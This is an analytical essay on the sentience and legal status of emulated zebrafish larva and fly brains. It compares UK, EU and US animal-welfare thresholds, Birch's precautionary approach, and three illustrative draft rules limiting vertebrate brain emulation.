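One weakness of the principle is that it gives the copy no more protection than the original. European rules on animal experiments do not cover five-day-old zebrafish, so a laboratory that treated the emulation exactly as it treats the larva would owe it no legal protection. Another weakness is that the principle covers only emulations. A modeller could avoid it by calling the work a simulation, and outsiders may not see the details that distinguish the two.

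### Birch's precautionary approach

In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) calls a system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that would be irresponsible to ignore, and is detailed enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions. A system that falls short but might qualify after more research is an "investigation priority". Birch argues that candidates are owed precautions in proportion to the risk, and he wants citizens' assemblies or similar bodies to judge what is proportionate.

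Birch's discussion of emulated animals starts with OpenWorm, a project that has been trying since 2011 to emulate the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*, and he imagines successors such as "OpenZebrafish". He argues that if a neuron-by-neuron emulation in a virtual or robotic body shows the same behaviour that made the animal a sentience candidate, the emulation is a candidate too. He accepts that sentience might depend on something too small to affect behaviour, but thinks we should not risk assuming that it does.

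Birch gives this behaviour more weight in an emulation than in a chatbot. A language model learns from human writing what people say about their feelings, so it can produce convincing signs of sentience without being sentient. He calls this the gaming problem. An emulated fish has no information about what convinces people, so he would take its behaviour at face value.

But an emulation of the mapped larvae would not automatically qualify as a sentience candidate. Birch counts all *adult* vertebrates as candidates and says further research should concentrate on juveniles and larvae. He also says that a perfect emulation of *C. elegans* would not be a candidate, because the worm is only an investigation priority. By the same reasoning, an emulated larva would have the same status as a living one, which is still open. Birch already lists adult insects as candidates, so an emulated adult fly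 would have a clearer claim to precautions than an emulated six-day-old fish.

Birch also worries about scale, because a laboratory that can run one virtual fish can run thousands, and could experiment on them without limit. He therefore wants rules that anticipate credible future technology, an approach he calls the run-ahead principle. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed a ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. Birch thinks the idea deserves debate, and that one sensible version would cover neuron-by-neuron emulation of sentience candidates. But he leans towards licensing, partly because emulations could replace experiments on live animals. Licensed teams would justify their work to an independent panel, report how many possible sentience candidates they create and immediately publish any behaviour that would suggest sentience in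 an animal.

### Four models of the fish

The table shows what each of the three views implies about pain in four kinds of model, all running on an ordinary computer.

| Model | Functionalism | Integrated information theory | Biological naturalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity forecaster | No: it predicts activity without reproducing the causes | No | No |
| Isolated eye-movement circuit | No: nothing in it plays the role of pain | No | No |
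| Swimming model without nociceptors, such as simZFish | No: it detects no harm and has no state that harm would change | No | No |
| Full emulation with nociceptive input | Possibly, if the larva feels pain and the model is detailed enough | No | No |

A functionalist can deny that a forecaster feels anything, however accurate it is, because neither the trace models nor the video model reproduces the causal chain by which an injury changes a fish's behavior. Even if a forecaster predicted a larva's escape from heat, that would be weak evidence of feeling, because it would have been trained to copy the recording. This resembles the gaming problem, in which a language model can show signs of feeling because it was trained to imitate human writing.

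The eye-movement circuit is a harder case because a good model of it may reproduce the causes of the real circuit's activity. But the circuit's job is to hold the eyes in position. The replacement argument implies at most that an artificial version inside a working brain would contribute to experience what the original does, not that the circuit feels anything alone. Integrated information theory leaves more room for experience if the hardware changes. The circuit works through loops, so a chip that physically reproduced them might have a trace of experience, though nothing in the theory implies that the experience would be painful.

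simZFish looks the most lifelike of the three because it has a body and swims, but none of its units represents harm or changes what the model later seeks or avoids. Functionalists have no reason to attribute pain to it, and Birch's behavioural test would not pick it out, since following stripes was never part of the evidence for fish sentience.

Emulating the whole brain without only the nociceptors, as Sandberg's suggestion might lead a team to do, would reduce one risk but not remove the others. The circuits that respond to harm would still be there, and other activity might set them off. In live larvae, switching on oxytocin neurons is enough to produce defensive movements. Birch stresses that sentience is broader than pain, and the model might also give up when its swimming has no effect, which requires no injury.

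Functionalists have to take the fourth model seriously. If injury signals in the larva change how it values its options, what it learns and what it does next, and if that organization is what makes the larva feel pain, then a copy with the same organization feels pain too. A functionalist who believes that larvae suffer can reject this conclusion only by naming a causal difference that matters. A minimal emulation differs from the larva in several ways that might matter, including its fixed synapses and its lack of chemical modulators and astroglia, but each improvement in fidelity would remove one of these differences.

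Behavioural tests could help show how close the copy is. An emulation that avoided warm water, and stopped avoiding it when given a virtual opioid, would reproduce some of the best evidence of nociception in the larva. Birch is slightly too confident, though, that gaming cannot occur here. Modellers will have to estimate whatever the wiring diagram leaves out, and they may adjust the model until it behaves like a fish. If they adjust it to avoid heat, its avoidance of heat is no longer independent evidence. They could prevent this by using the pain experiments only to test the finished model.

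## Where the law places fish, and how a vertebrate limit on emulation could be written

If laboratories followed Sandberg's principle and treated an emulated larva as they must treat a living one, the law on living larvae would determine how much care the emulation received. That law varies with the country, the age of the fish and, in the United States, who funds the research.

### British and European rules

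The UK Parliament's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* covers every vertebrate except humans, along with decapods and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their relatives). It sets no minimum age, so nothing in it excludes zebrafish larvae. The Act requires the government to maintain an Animal Sentience Committee, which may report on whether ministers have had "all due regard" to the ways a policy might harm animals' welfare. A minister must give Parliament a response to the report within three months, not counting long recesses, but doesn't have to follow the committee's advice. The Act bans nothing, creates no offences and places no duties on laboratories that work with larvae.

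The UK Parliament's *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* protects living vertebrates other than humans, and living cephalopods. A larval fish gains protection when it "becomes capable of independent feeding". From then on, researchers need licences, training and ethical review, and the harm of the experiment must be weighed against its benefits. The Animal Sentience Committee's *Welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of ‘animals’*, published in January 2026, lists these safeguards and criticises the lack of them for crabs. The committee wants Parliament to use the 2022 definition of an animal throughout animal law. The only effect it lists for the 1986 Act is the addition of decapods, so it apparently does not intend to change the age at which fish gain protection.

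The European Union's Directive 2010/63 uses the same test. It covers live non-human vertebrates, including "independently feeding larval forms", but gives no age in days. In a later decision on how countries report their animal experiments, the European Union (2020) defines independent feeding as starting when the gut is open from end to end and the fish would normally take food. The timing depends on temperature, and the decision sets it at 5 dpf for zebrafish kept at about 28 °C.

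That figure is for statistics, but people also use it to decide which fish the law protects. Archived British guidance, *Use of Standard Genetically Altered (GA) zebrafish (Danio rerio) breeding protocols*, gives the same age for the same temperature. *EU Directive 2010/63/EU on the protection of animals used for scientific purposes*, a guide from Norecopa, a Norwegian organisation that promotes alternatives to animal experiments, describes using 120 hours as the cutoff as common practice. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, treats a toxicity test that ends at 96 hours as outside the Directive because the fish have not reached that age.

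The Commission has considered an earlier threshold of 72 hours. EARA, an association that defends animal research, says that it and the European Zebrafish Society persuaded the Commission to drop the idea by showing that its scientific assumptions were wrong. EARA had an interest in the outcome, because the change would have brought millions more larvae under the rules. EARA may well be right that larvae do not feed at 72 hours, but that is poor evidence about whether they can suffer.

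### American rules

The US Public Health Service's policy on the research it supports covers "any live, vertebrate animal". Officials apply it to fish from hatching, which for zebrafish is about 3 dpf. According to *Hatching Fish* (2016), the National Institutes of Health (NIH) introduced this threshold in 2009 by analogy with the hatching of chickens. Zebrafish researchers had traditionally used 7 dpf.

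In *Reducing Administrative Burden in Zebrafish Programs and Grant to Protocol Congruence Review*, a presentation for the NIH office that interprets the policy, Pritchard and Mason (2021) defend the earlier age as a precaution. They note that scientists have not agreed that newly hatched fish feel no pain. Under US government principles, researchers should assume that whatever hurts people may hurt other animals "unless the contrary is established". Pritchard and Mason add that larvae at 5 dpf respond to some noxious stimuli as adults do, so protection should be in place by then.

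NIH's *Guidelines for Animal Study Proposals using Zebrafish* (revised August 2026), which cover its own laboratories, keep the hatching threshold but differ on pain. They state that at 7 dpf, the circuitry a fish needs to experience pain "has not yet developed". Staff may kill larvae of 3 to 7 dpf with bleach alone, but from 8 dpf they must first chill or anaesthetize the fish.

NIH's claim goes beyond the evidence. The 11 papers it cites are mostly about forebrain growth, learning and social behaviour. They may support the narrower claim that the pallium is immature at this age, but nobody has established which circuit produces pain in any animal. The hatching rule is weak evidence that officials believe larvae suffer, since NIH follows the rule while rejecting that belief.

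Fish have no protection at any age under the US Animal Welfare Act. The Act's definition of an animal in the U.S. Code names dogs, cats, monkeys, guinea pigs, hamsters and rabbits, and lets the Secretary of Agriculture add any "other warm-blooded animal". It excludes rats, mice and birds bred for research by name, and fish because they are cold-blooded. *H.R. 2976* (2025), the *Cold-blooded Animal Research and Exhibition Act*, would add cold-blooded species, but LegiScan still lists the bill as referred to the House Committee on Agriculture. An American laboratory without Public Health Service money may therefore have no legal duties toward its larvae under either federal rule.

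### The mapped fish and the thresholds

The larvae in the brain maps were all past the American hatching threshold and at or just past the European one.

| Mapped fish | Age | Hours past hatching (72 hours) | Hours past the European threshold (120 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Svara and colleagues | 5 dpf | 48 | 0 |
| Hildebrand and colleagues | 5.5 dpf | 60 | 12 |
| Fish Fire&Wire | 6 dpf | 72 | 24 |
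| Fish1 and Fish1.5 | 7 dpf | 96 | 48 |

The table compares ages only. The rules that governed each experiment depended on the laboratory's location and funding. Published ages are also rounded, so a "5 dpf" larva may have been a few hours younger or older than 120 hours. A larva of that age raised in cooler water might not yet have been able to feed.

In Europe, zebrafish are unprotected only until they reach 120 hours of age, so a larva described as five days old may or may not be protected. Under Sandberg's principle, a European laboratory that emulated Fish1 or the *Fish Fire&Wire* larva would have to apply the safeguards of a licensed animal experiment. If it emulated Svara's fish, it might not have to apply any.

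### Why animal law leaves out software

None of these laws covers an emulation of any fish. The 1986 Act, the Directive and the Public Health Service policy apply only to "living" or "live" animals. Under the 1986 Act, an animal remains alive until its circulation stops permanently or its brain is destroyed. A computer model has no circulation, and researchers have already cut up the brain of the fish it copies.

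The US Animal Welfare Act covers dead animals as well as live ones, but a file of synapses isn't a dead animal, and the Act doesn't cover fish. The 2022 Act doesn't use the word "living", but it still wouldn't cover an emulation, because British law defines a vertebrate as an animal of the subphylum Vertebrata. Ministers can extend both British Acts to more invertebrates, but those must also be animals, so Parliament would need to pass a new law to cover emulations.

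Animal law applies to some of the work needed to make an emulation. Lueckmann and colleagues filmed a six-day-old larva in the United States, and a team that did the same in Europe would be experimenting on a protected animal. A government could in principle refuse permission for recordings intended for emulation, but this would not affect data already public. The Animal Sentience Committee could also report on a British policy of funding emulation, but only on the harm to real animals, such as the fish that laboratories film and kill.

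The British and EU definitions exclude humans, so a vertebrate limit that copied them would restrict emulations of fish and mice but not of people. These laws also now protect some invertebrates. *Becoming Legal Animals* describes British laboratory fish as protected simply because they have a spine, but the 1986 Act also protects the octopus, which has none. Anyone who proposed a limit for vertebrates alone would have to explain why it left out octopuses.

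Some legal duties also have no obvious equivalent for software. Norecopa reports that new EU requirements for the care and housing of zebrafish apply from 4 December 2026. An emulation doesn't need clean water, so a law that only classified it as a fish wouldn't make clear what its owner has to do.

### Proposals on artificial sentience

*Artificial Suffering* (Metzinger, 2021) proposes the ban until 2050 that Birch thinks worth debating. The ban would apply worldwide to research that "directly aims at or knowingly risks" artificial consciousness in "post-biotic carrier systems", which would include computers. A team that emulates a larva to study swimming does not aim at consciousness. Whether it knowingly risks consciousness depends on what its members believe and how small a chance counts as a risk.

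Suppose two laboratories run the same model. One has read the research on fish pain and estimates a ten percent chance that the model can feel, while the other has never considered the question. Only the first knowingly takes a risk, so a literal reading would penalize the more careful laboratory. A law could avoid this by requiring every team to assess the risk before running a model.

Metzinger intends the ban as a starting point. Further research would tie it to more detailed rules, and might justify lifting it before 2050 or keeping it longer. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) replies that the proposal is unsound as it stands because it rests on a category error. Even if Metzinger's argument is accepted, the ban needs more precise wording to make clear which brain models it covers.

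Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, prefer voluntary commitments. They propose five principles on research aims and procedures, knowledge sharing and what organisations tell the public. They want even organisations that do not study consciousness to adopt such principles, because developers might create a conscious system by accident. Their reasoning applies well to emulation laboratories. But a voluntary commitment binds only those who make it, and the laboratories most worried about suffering are probably the most likely to sign.

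Some state legislators in the United States want the law to deny that AI systems are sentient or can be legal persons. Denying personhood would not prevent a vertebrate limit, since the law protects fish without treating them as persons. A declaration that AI systems are not sentient would not be evidence about what an emulation feels, but it would remove the official welfare reason for a limit. Legislators could still restrict which emulations people run.

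None of these laws or proposals contains a vertebrate limit. Metzinger's ban does not depend on which animal a model copies, and the version Birch considers sensible would also cover emulations of adult insects. The three drafts that follow are illustrations and do not come from any legislator or campaign group.

### Draft A: any model built from vertebrate brain data

> *Illustration.* No person may run a computer model built from data on the brain of a vertebrate, including a human.

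An inspector could apply this draft without deciding whether a model is an emulation or how faithful it is. The ZAPBench forecasters, for example, are clearly covered because their makers trained them on recordings of a fish's brain.

The words "built from" are difficult to apply because many kinds of program use brain data in some way. The networks that trace neurons through electron-microscope images are trained on pictures of brains, so they are built from brain data even though they do not model a brain. A language model's training data may include thousands of neuroscience papers and the measurements in them. A model of a fly might use one number from an experiment on mice, such as how quickly a synapse recovers. Google's researchers also trained programs on the output of simZFish, and those programs contain fish data only indirectly.

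More careful wording would exclude most of these cases:

A vertebrate limit could read, "No person may run a computer model that represents the activity of neurons if its makers set its connections or other values mainly from measurements of a vertebrate brain, including a human brain."

This definition excludes the tracing networks and the language model, because neither represents neurons' activity. The word "mainly" probably excludes the fly model too. simZFish is a borderline case because its designers chose some values by hand, so an inspector would have to decide how many of its values came from measurements. Listing examples in official guidance could be an easier way to settle such cases than writing a perfect definition.

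### Draft B: a minimal emulation at a protected stage

> *Illustration.* No person may run a minimal brain emulation of a human, or of any other vertebrate at a stage of development at which the law protects living animals of that species.

This draft uses the five conditions that Zanichelli and colleagues set for a minimal brain emulation. They wrote these conditions for scientists, who can work with words like "approximately", but someone facing a fine needs to know whether a model is over the legal limit.

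| Condition | A case that is hard to decide | Wording that would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately all neurons | 100,000 neurons, when the true total may be 100,000 or 140,000 | At least 90 percent of an official count for the species and age |
| Accurate connectome | A model based on Fish1 before proofreading | A minimum share of synapses traced to both cells |
| Diversity of cell types | Only two types, excitatory and inhibitory | A minimum number of types for each species |
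| Point neurons or better | A model that calculates the chance of a spike | Any model that produces separate spikes for each neuron |
| Timescale of spikes | Steps of 20 milliseconds | Steps of 5 milliseconds or less |

The numbers in the last column are only examples. Any number would make the rule easier to apply, but a model one neuron short of the minimum would fall outside it, even though nobody thinks a single neuron decides whether a fish can suffer. Regulators would also have to revise the numbers as the maps improve. The 1986 Act offers a precedent, since it lets a minister change, without a new Act, the stage at which larvae gain protection.

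The phrase about a protected stage is harder to fix. A brain without a body can't feed, so the rule would have to refer to the animal the team copied. But a model may draw on several animals, with wiring from a five-day-old fish, recordings from a six-day-old and ion channels from adults. The simplest solution is to use the age of the fish that supplied the wiring, because an emulation needs a connectome and the teams that map connectomes normally publish the fish's age.

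A model that includes growth can reach the European threshold while it is running. If a team starts with a brain at 4 dpf, the model reaches the threshold after 24 simulated hours. The law could require the team to stop the run at that point, or it could cover the model from the start if the model can grow past the threshold.

Drafters also have to choose a threshold. If they used independent feeding, Svara's fish would still be a borderline case, and lawyers could dispute whether the limit applied because water temperature affects how fast larvae develop. Hatching would clearly include every mapped fish, since all were at least two days past it. It would also follow the more cautious of the existing rules, though according to NIH's own guidelines, larvae of this age do not feel pain.

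The phrase "of a vertebrate" also needs a definition. A team could average the wiring of several fish, or alter some connections, and claim that the result no longer copies any zebrafish. If wiring varies as much between zebrafish as it does between roundworms, a model with a tenth of its connections changed would still be within the natural range. A rule based on where the wiring came from would work better than one based on its resemblance to a real animal's. It could cover any emulation whose connectome derives mainly from vertebrates, however much the team has edited it.

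### Draft C: licensed emulation

> *Illustration.* Draft B applies, except that a licensing body may allow a named team to run an emulation for a stated purpose. The licence must restrict noxious input, running time and the number of copies.

Draft C has all the definitional problems of Draft B and adds three terms that need definitions of their own.

"Noxious input" could mean any signal that reaches the model's nociceptors. That is precise but too narrow, because a team could bypass the nociceptors and switch on the model's oxytocin neurons directly. It could also mean anything a living larva avoids, but that would cover darkness, which was part of the ZAPBench recording, as well as warm water. The most workable option is a published list, which could name heat above a set temperature, acid, mustard oil, electric shock and direct stimulation of neurons known to respond to harm. Regulators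 would then have to decide whether to add the drifting stripes that make a larva give up but cause no injury.

The list should still apply if the team gives the model virtual painkillers. Under the Directive, an experiment on a living animal remains covered even if anaesthesia removes the pain. This approach makes even more sense for an emulation, because nobody can yet check whether a virtual painkiller has removed any pain.

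"Running time" could mean the time that passes in the laboratory or the time simulated in the model. An emulation that runs at 100 times natural speed for ten hours simulates 1,000 hours of activity, or almost 42 days. If the concern is how long an animal might suffer, the licence should limit simulated time.

"Copies" sounds simple until a team starts adjusting its model. To estimate synapse strengths, modellers may run thousands of versions with slightly different values. No two are identical, so a team could say that none is a copy of another. A licence should therefore count every version that runs separately, and ignore files in storage. It could then combine the limits on time and copies:

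total simulated time = simulated hours of version 1 + simulated hours of version 2 + …

A thousand versions that each run for two simulated hours use 2,000 hours in total, about as much as one version that runs for 83 days. Nobody knows whether the two are equally bad, but a single limit on total simulated hours would stop a team from getting around a time limit by adding copies, or a limit on copies by running one for longer.

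Inspectors could check this total more easily than they can count living larvae. NIH lets its laboratories estimate larval numbers because one mating can produce 20 to 300 offspring. A computer can log every run, but an inspector would still need some assurance that the log is complete.

Draft C is vaguest about when a panel should grant a licence. A panel could weigh harm against benefit, as British regulators do for animal experiments, but the harm to an emulation may be zero. If each panel guessed whether an emulation can suffer, identical projects could get different decisions. The law could require panels to assume, for licensing purposes, that an emulation can suffer whenever the animal it copies has legal protection. Panels would then have to judge only how severe the planned treatment would be for a living fish.

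## What a vertebrate limit would stop and what it would let through

Nobody has yet built a minimal emulation of a vertebrate brain, so what research a limit would stop today depends on its wording. Draft A bans models of neural activity whose values come mainly from measurements of vertebrate brains. Draft B bans minimal brain emulations of humans, and of other vertebrates at an age when the law protects the living animal. Draft C lets a licensed team run the emulations that Draft B bans.

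| Case | Does it exist? | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filming live larvae and mapping their brains | Yes | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Activity forecasters for ZAPBench | Yes | Stops | Allows | Allows |
| Rate model of the eye-movement circuit | Yes | Stops | Allows | Allows |
| simZFish | Yes | Probably stops | Allows | Allows |
| Supercomputer model of the mouse cortex | Yes | Stops | Allows | Allows |
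| Full emulation of a 6 dpf zebrafish | No | Stops | Stops | Requires a licence |
| Full emulation of a 4 dpf zebrafish | No | Stops | Stops only if protection starts at hatching | Requires a licence only if protection starts at hatching |
| Full emulation of an adult fly | A company claims so | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Full emulation of an adult *Danionella* | No | Stops | Stops | Requires a licence |
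| Full emulation of an adult mouse | No | Stops | Stops | Requires a licence |

Draft A would end a good deal of current research, much of it on models that hardly anyone has reason to think can feel. Examples include the ZAPBench forecasters and a model of the mouse cortex that ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* reports that the mouse model has nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and describes plans to use it to study conditions such as Alzheimer's disease and epilepsy.

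simZFish was a borderline case under Draft A because its designers chose some values by hand. Its origins suggest that the draft would cover it. Robohub's *Simulated zebrafish and a vision equipped robotic fish reveal how the body shapes brain circuits* traces the brain circuit to a best-fit wiring diagram from a laboratory at Duke University. That laboratory had recorded 3,070 neurons in 12 larvae and the behaviour of 38, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The body is mostly engineering, but the brain comes largely from fish.

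Draft B would stop none of the models that exist. The mouse cortex model has only about a seventh of a mouse's neurons, and nobody has mapped the synapses of a whole mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues also mention a human-scale simulation that used 14,000 graphics processors. Draft B would allow that simulation because the people who built it had no human connectome to copy, yet it would stop an emulation of a fish with 140,000 neurons. A defender of the draft could answer that a simulation with guessed wiring doesn't copy anybody. That answer is fair if the worry is about copying a creature that can suffer, but weaker if the worry is about any large, brain-like network.

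The same gap could matter for mice. Eon Systems, a startup, plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Asimov Press cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that a full map of the mouse brain would take up to 17 years, with $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading alone. Asimov Press itself estimates about five years and $100 million. By either estimate, a mouse model finished in two years would probably lack an accurate connectome, so Draft B would not apply to it.

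None of the drafts restricts work on live animals, so laboratories could go on filming larvae, killing them, slicing their brains and publishing the maps. Draft B forbids only the final step of emulating the brain, which will also be the cheapest step once the map is finished.

### What science would lose

Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to find out in small animals which biological details an emulation needs. For example, a team could build a fish model that includes glia and chemical modulators, then remove one component at a time and test each version against experiments on live fish. If removing a component made no difference, a mouse model could probably do without it too. Each unnecessary detail would waste far more money and computing time in a mouse model, because a mouse's brain is much larger. Under Draft B, nobody could run this test on the whole brain of a six-day-old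 fish.

Researchers also need small animals to learn how to infer a neuron's behavior from its shape, connections and molecules. They will have to do this for most of a mouse's brain, because they can record at most about a million of its neurons at once, or a little over one percent. To learn the method, they need animals in which they can measure both structure and activity across most of the brain. Of the five species in the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, the zebrafish is the only vertebrate in which this is practical.

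Researchers could still learn a lot from the worm under a vertebrate limit. Zanichelli and colleagues think it is probably the only one of these animals that researchers can model in extremely fine detail. One model, BAAIWorm, represents 136 of the worm's neurons with separate compartments and 14 types of ion channel. In another project, researchers activated single neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the wiring diagram did not predict, partly because chemicals travelled outside the synapses. This suggests that a wiring diagram alone may not be enough to emulate a brain.

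But experiments on worms can't show whether the same chemicals matter as much in a vertebrate. Many of a worm's neurons use graded voltages where fish neurons fire spikes, and the worm relies unusually heavily on signals outside synapses. A modeller who took the worm as a guide might spend years on details that a fish or mouse emulation could leave out.

Flies are a better substitute because their neurons spike and their wiring diagrams are finished. Shiu and colleagues built a model of the adult fly brain with over 127,400 neurons. They gave every neuron the same simple spiking rule and adjusted only one number, the overall strength of the synapses. The model got 91 percent of 164 experimental predictions right, although these mostly concerned feeding and grooming. It left out gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between neurons, and its neurons were silent until something stimulated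 them. Researchers could add these features to a fly model one by one and see whether its predictions improved, without using a vertebrate.

In some ways the fly would be the better test. An adult fly's brain stays fairly stable, while a larval zebrafish's can change within hours. A fly can remember a rejected courtship or the outcome of a fight, and individual flies have habits, such as turning left, that last for days, so a fly emulation would face harder tests of memory and individuality than an emulation of a six-day-old fish.

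The fly's main disadvantage is that researchers can't easily watch its whole brain, because air-filled tubes scatter the light and the outer shell is partly opaque. Hamilton (2026), in *Why a brain research lab is switching from fruit flies to tiny fish*, reports that Janelia, long famous for its fly research, is moving to *Danionella* for this reason. Gerald Rubin, who helped found Janelia, told Hamilton that understanding how the brain works as a whole requires seeing all the neurons fire at once. Better microscopes may reduce this disadvantage. One team has already imaged the whole fly brain 28 times a second after removing the air tubes, but the resolution was too low to separate every cell.

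Better microscopes can't make up for the fly's lack of a vertebrate brain. He, Morra and Naumann (2025) discuss a study that found that larval zebrafish share organizational features with mammalian brain networks, including some that researchers have mapped extensively in people. The study also used connections and genetic markers to predict which parts of the fish's brain would be active together. Researchers can use a fly to test the general method of predicting activity from structure, but not to test whether a rule that works in a pallium also works in a cortex.

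The effect of banning fish emulation depends partly on whether mammalian emulation would be allowed later. If a country permanently banned all vertebrate emulations, including those of mice and humans, nobody there would need to emulate the fish as practice for emulating mammals. The country would still lose what the fish could teach about brains in general, and any benefits of mammalian emulation. A ban meant to be temporary would also hold back some of the evidence needed to decide whether to lift it.

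Draft B would still allow partial models. The eye-movement model has about 3,000 neurons, and a team could build similar models of the tectum or the hindbrain. The team could even model 89 percent of the brain and stay below the threshold. Much of the science could therefore continue, along with most of whatever the ban was supposed to prevent. A regulator could close this loophole by lowering the threshold, but that would stop more of the research that Draft B was designed to spare.

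### A fly with as many neurons

The fly's brain has about as many neurons as the larva's. FlyWire's map of it has more than 50 million synapses, about twice as many as Fish1 probably contains, though the two projects count synapses differently. A limit that bans emulating the fish but allows emulating the fly therefore can't be justified by the number of neurons or synapses.

Fly emulation is also further along. Eon Systems claims to have connected a complete fly emulation to a simulated body. Its brain model has over 125,000 neurons and follows the one by Shiu and colleagues. The new part is the link between brain and body, which The Decoder notes the company had not released. Philip Shiu owns shares in Eon and co-wrote the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, so that report's favourable account of his model is not independent.

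Shiu and colleagues' fly model includes about 91 percent of the 139,255 neurons that FlyWire mapped, which meets the report's threshold of 90 percent but not the website's 95. It uses point neurons and a proofread connectome. It is probably weakest on the diversity of cell types, since every neuron follows the same rule. If a fish model reached the same stage, lawyers would argue over whether Draft B applied, but none of the drafts applies to the fly model.

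The best defence of this distinction is ancestry. Apart from ourselves, mammals are the animals people are most confident can suffer. If mammals inherited some of the brain structures that produce feeling from an early vertebrate, fish may have a version of them too. Nelson Spruston, Janelia's executive director, makes a similar point about research when he tells Hamilton that our brains share many features with fish brains. Flies evolved separately, so any feeling they have probably depends on different structures.

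Defenders of the limit can also point to the pain experiments on adult fish, which are more numerous and more varied than those behind the insects' score on the 2014 checklist. They can add research on fear, such as Kenney's *Individual differences in fear memory expression engage distinct functional brain networks*. It describes tests of more than 300 adult zebrafish, many of which later froze or tried to flee in a tank where they had smelled an alarm substance. Such a memory is more than a reflex, although it doesn't prove that the fish have feelings.

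This evidence does not apply well to the immature fish whose brains researchers have mapped. Birch counts adult insects as sentience candidates but leaves fish larvae for further research.

A vertebrate limit makes more sense for an adult *Danionella* than for the larval zebrafish. Hamilton estimates that the adult *Danionella* has about three times as many neurons as a fly. It swims in schools, courts mates, and defends territory with clicking sounds. The case for caution is even stronger for a mouse. But if the concern is mice, a limit on emulating mammals would cover them, still allow fish emulations, and restrict much less research. If the concern is any animal with a realistic chance of feeling, the limit should also cover adult flies.

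A vertebrate limit could increase the expected number of emulated animals that feel, because it doesn't cap the number of emulated flies. Suppose someone gives an emulated larva a ten percent chance of feeling and an emulated fly two percent. Five flies would then add as much to the expected number as one larva (5 × 0.02 = 0.1), and a laboratory that ran a thousand flies instead of one larva would raise it from 0.1 to 20. These chances are illustrative, and someone who thinks insects feel nothing would put the fly's chance at zero.

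### How many copies one processor could hold

Zanichelli and colleagues give no computing estimate for the larval zebrafish because they could not find a reliable count of its synapses. If their figures for mouse neurons also held for the fish, emulating its 140,000 neurons would take about 0.04 to 0.6 trillion calculations a second and 2.1 to 4.2 GB of memory, so a single graphics card might be enough.

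The simulation might not run at natural speed, however. Simulations typically update every neuron and synapse once every 0.1 milliseconds. A program that read all 4.2 GB at each update would have to move 42 terabytes a second, far more than an ordinary card can manage. Software that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives would avoid most of this work. The fish may also need less memory than the mouse figures suggest, because Fish1 has a little over 200 synapses per neuron, compared with about 4,400 in a mapped piece of mouse cortex.

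However, a faithful emulation may need more detail than these estimates include. The upper figures are for neurons with five compartments each, and leave out glia, chemical modulators and lasting memory. If a faithful emulation needed a hundred times as much computer memory, it would take up to 420 GB. That would fit in two of the largest data-centre processors in the report, which have 288 GB each, and a university department could afford two.

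At the original estimate, one such processor could hold 68 to 137 fish, and a thousand could hold 68,000 to 137,000. Researchers would have good reasons to run many copies. To learn what each neuron does, for example, a team could silence each of the 140,000 neurons in turn for ten seconds. At natural speed, this would take 16 days with one copy or about four hours with a hundred. The same experiment on live larvae would take well over a hundred fish.

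This makes the case for precaution stronger, because the number of animals at risk no longer depends on tanks, food or breeding. The copies are also identical, so a mistake about whether one can feel is a mistake about all of them. If there is a ten percent chance that the emulation can feel, a run of 100,000 copies carries a ten percent chance that all of them can feel and a ninety percent chance that none can.

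The low cost of running a model also makes a limit harder to enforce. An inspector can find an aquarium, but a personal computer simulating a fish looks like one running a game. The model would be easy to share. If it stored each of 30 million connections as three four-byte numbers (the sending neuron, the receiving neuron and the strength), the wiring would fill 360 megabytes, less than many films. Users would not need the hundreds of terabytes of images used to make the map.

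The fly's case suggests how quickly a virtual fish could spread. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced on 3 September 2026 that the male fly's map had been published, with a public dataset. Eleven days later, Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) described a craze for virtual flies that played video games, controlled a robot and traded cryptocurrency. One worried commenter suggested that people were torturing the fly. Mineault replied that the virtual flies are not conscious, and that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find lack a complete loop from the senses to movement. The fly that played Beat Saber, for instance, had been trained on one song and hardly used what it saw.

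A hobbyist running a simulated fish might still break the law. Draft B's only test is whether a minimal emulation is running, regardless of whether the model has a body or can play a game. A complete spiking model of a fish brain would count even if a separate program did all the playing.

Inspectors also couldn't rely on the simulated animal's behavior. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes how he and three colleagues connected a worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly's body. They trained an artificial neural network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements, and the fly walked very realistically. The team calls the result biologically meaningless. A virtual fish could likewise swim perfectly whether its model contained a fish's wiring, a worm's wiring or no animal's wiring at all.

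Regulators would have more control over the data before it becomes public. Janelia asks each laboratory that wants early access to the *Fish Fire&Wire* data to fill in a form and not to pass the data on, so it knows which groups are using it. A licensing body could keep a similar register, but it would only work while the data stayed restricted. Researchers want the finished map to be widely available because its main use is tracing circuits, which no draft restricts.

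### Prohibition, permission and licensing

A ban would be easier to impose now than later. Nobody has built a complete model of the larval zebrafish brain, so a ban like Draft B would close no existing project, but no government could recall such a model once it was on the internet. Even a small chance that larvae suffer may be enough to justify a ban if the number of copies could reach millions and nobody has a test that would reveal their suffering. A ban is also simpler than licensing, since no panel has to guess how bad an experiment would be for a virtual fish. However, the same reasoning applies to the adult fly, which the vertebrate limit does not cover.

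The argument for permitting emulations of larval zebrafish is that replacing a live larva with a virtual one in an equally harmful experiment would reduce the expected harm or leave it unchanged. A copy can share a larva's pain only if the larva feels pain, so on the evidence from the fish, the copy is no more likely to suffer than the animal it replaces. Laboratories already expose hundreds of larvae to acid and heat, and Asimov Press expects accurate emulations would let researchers run at least some experiments digitally first.

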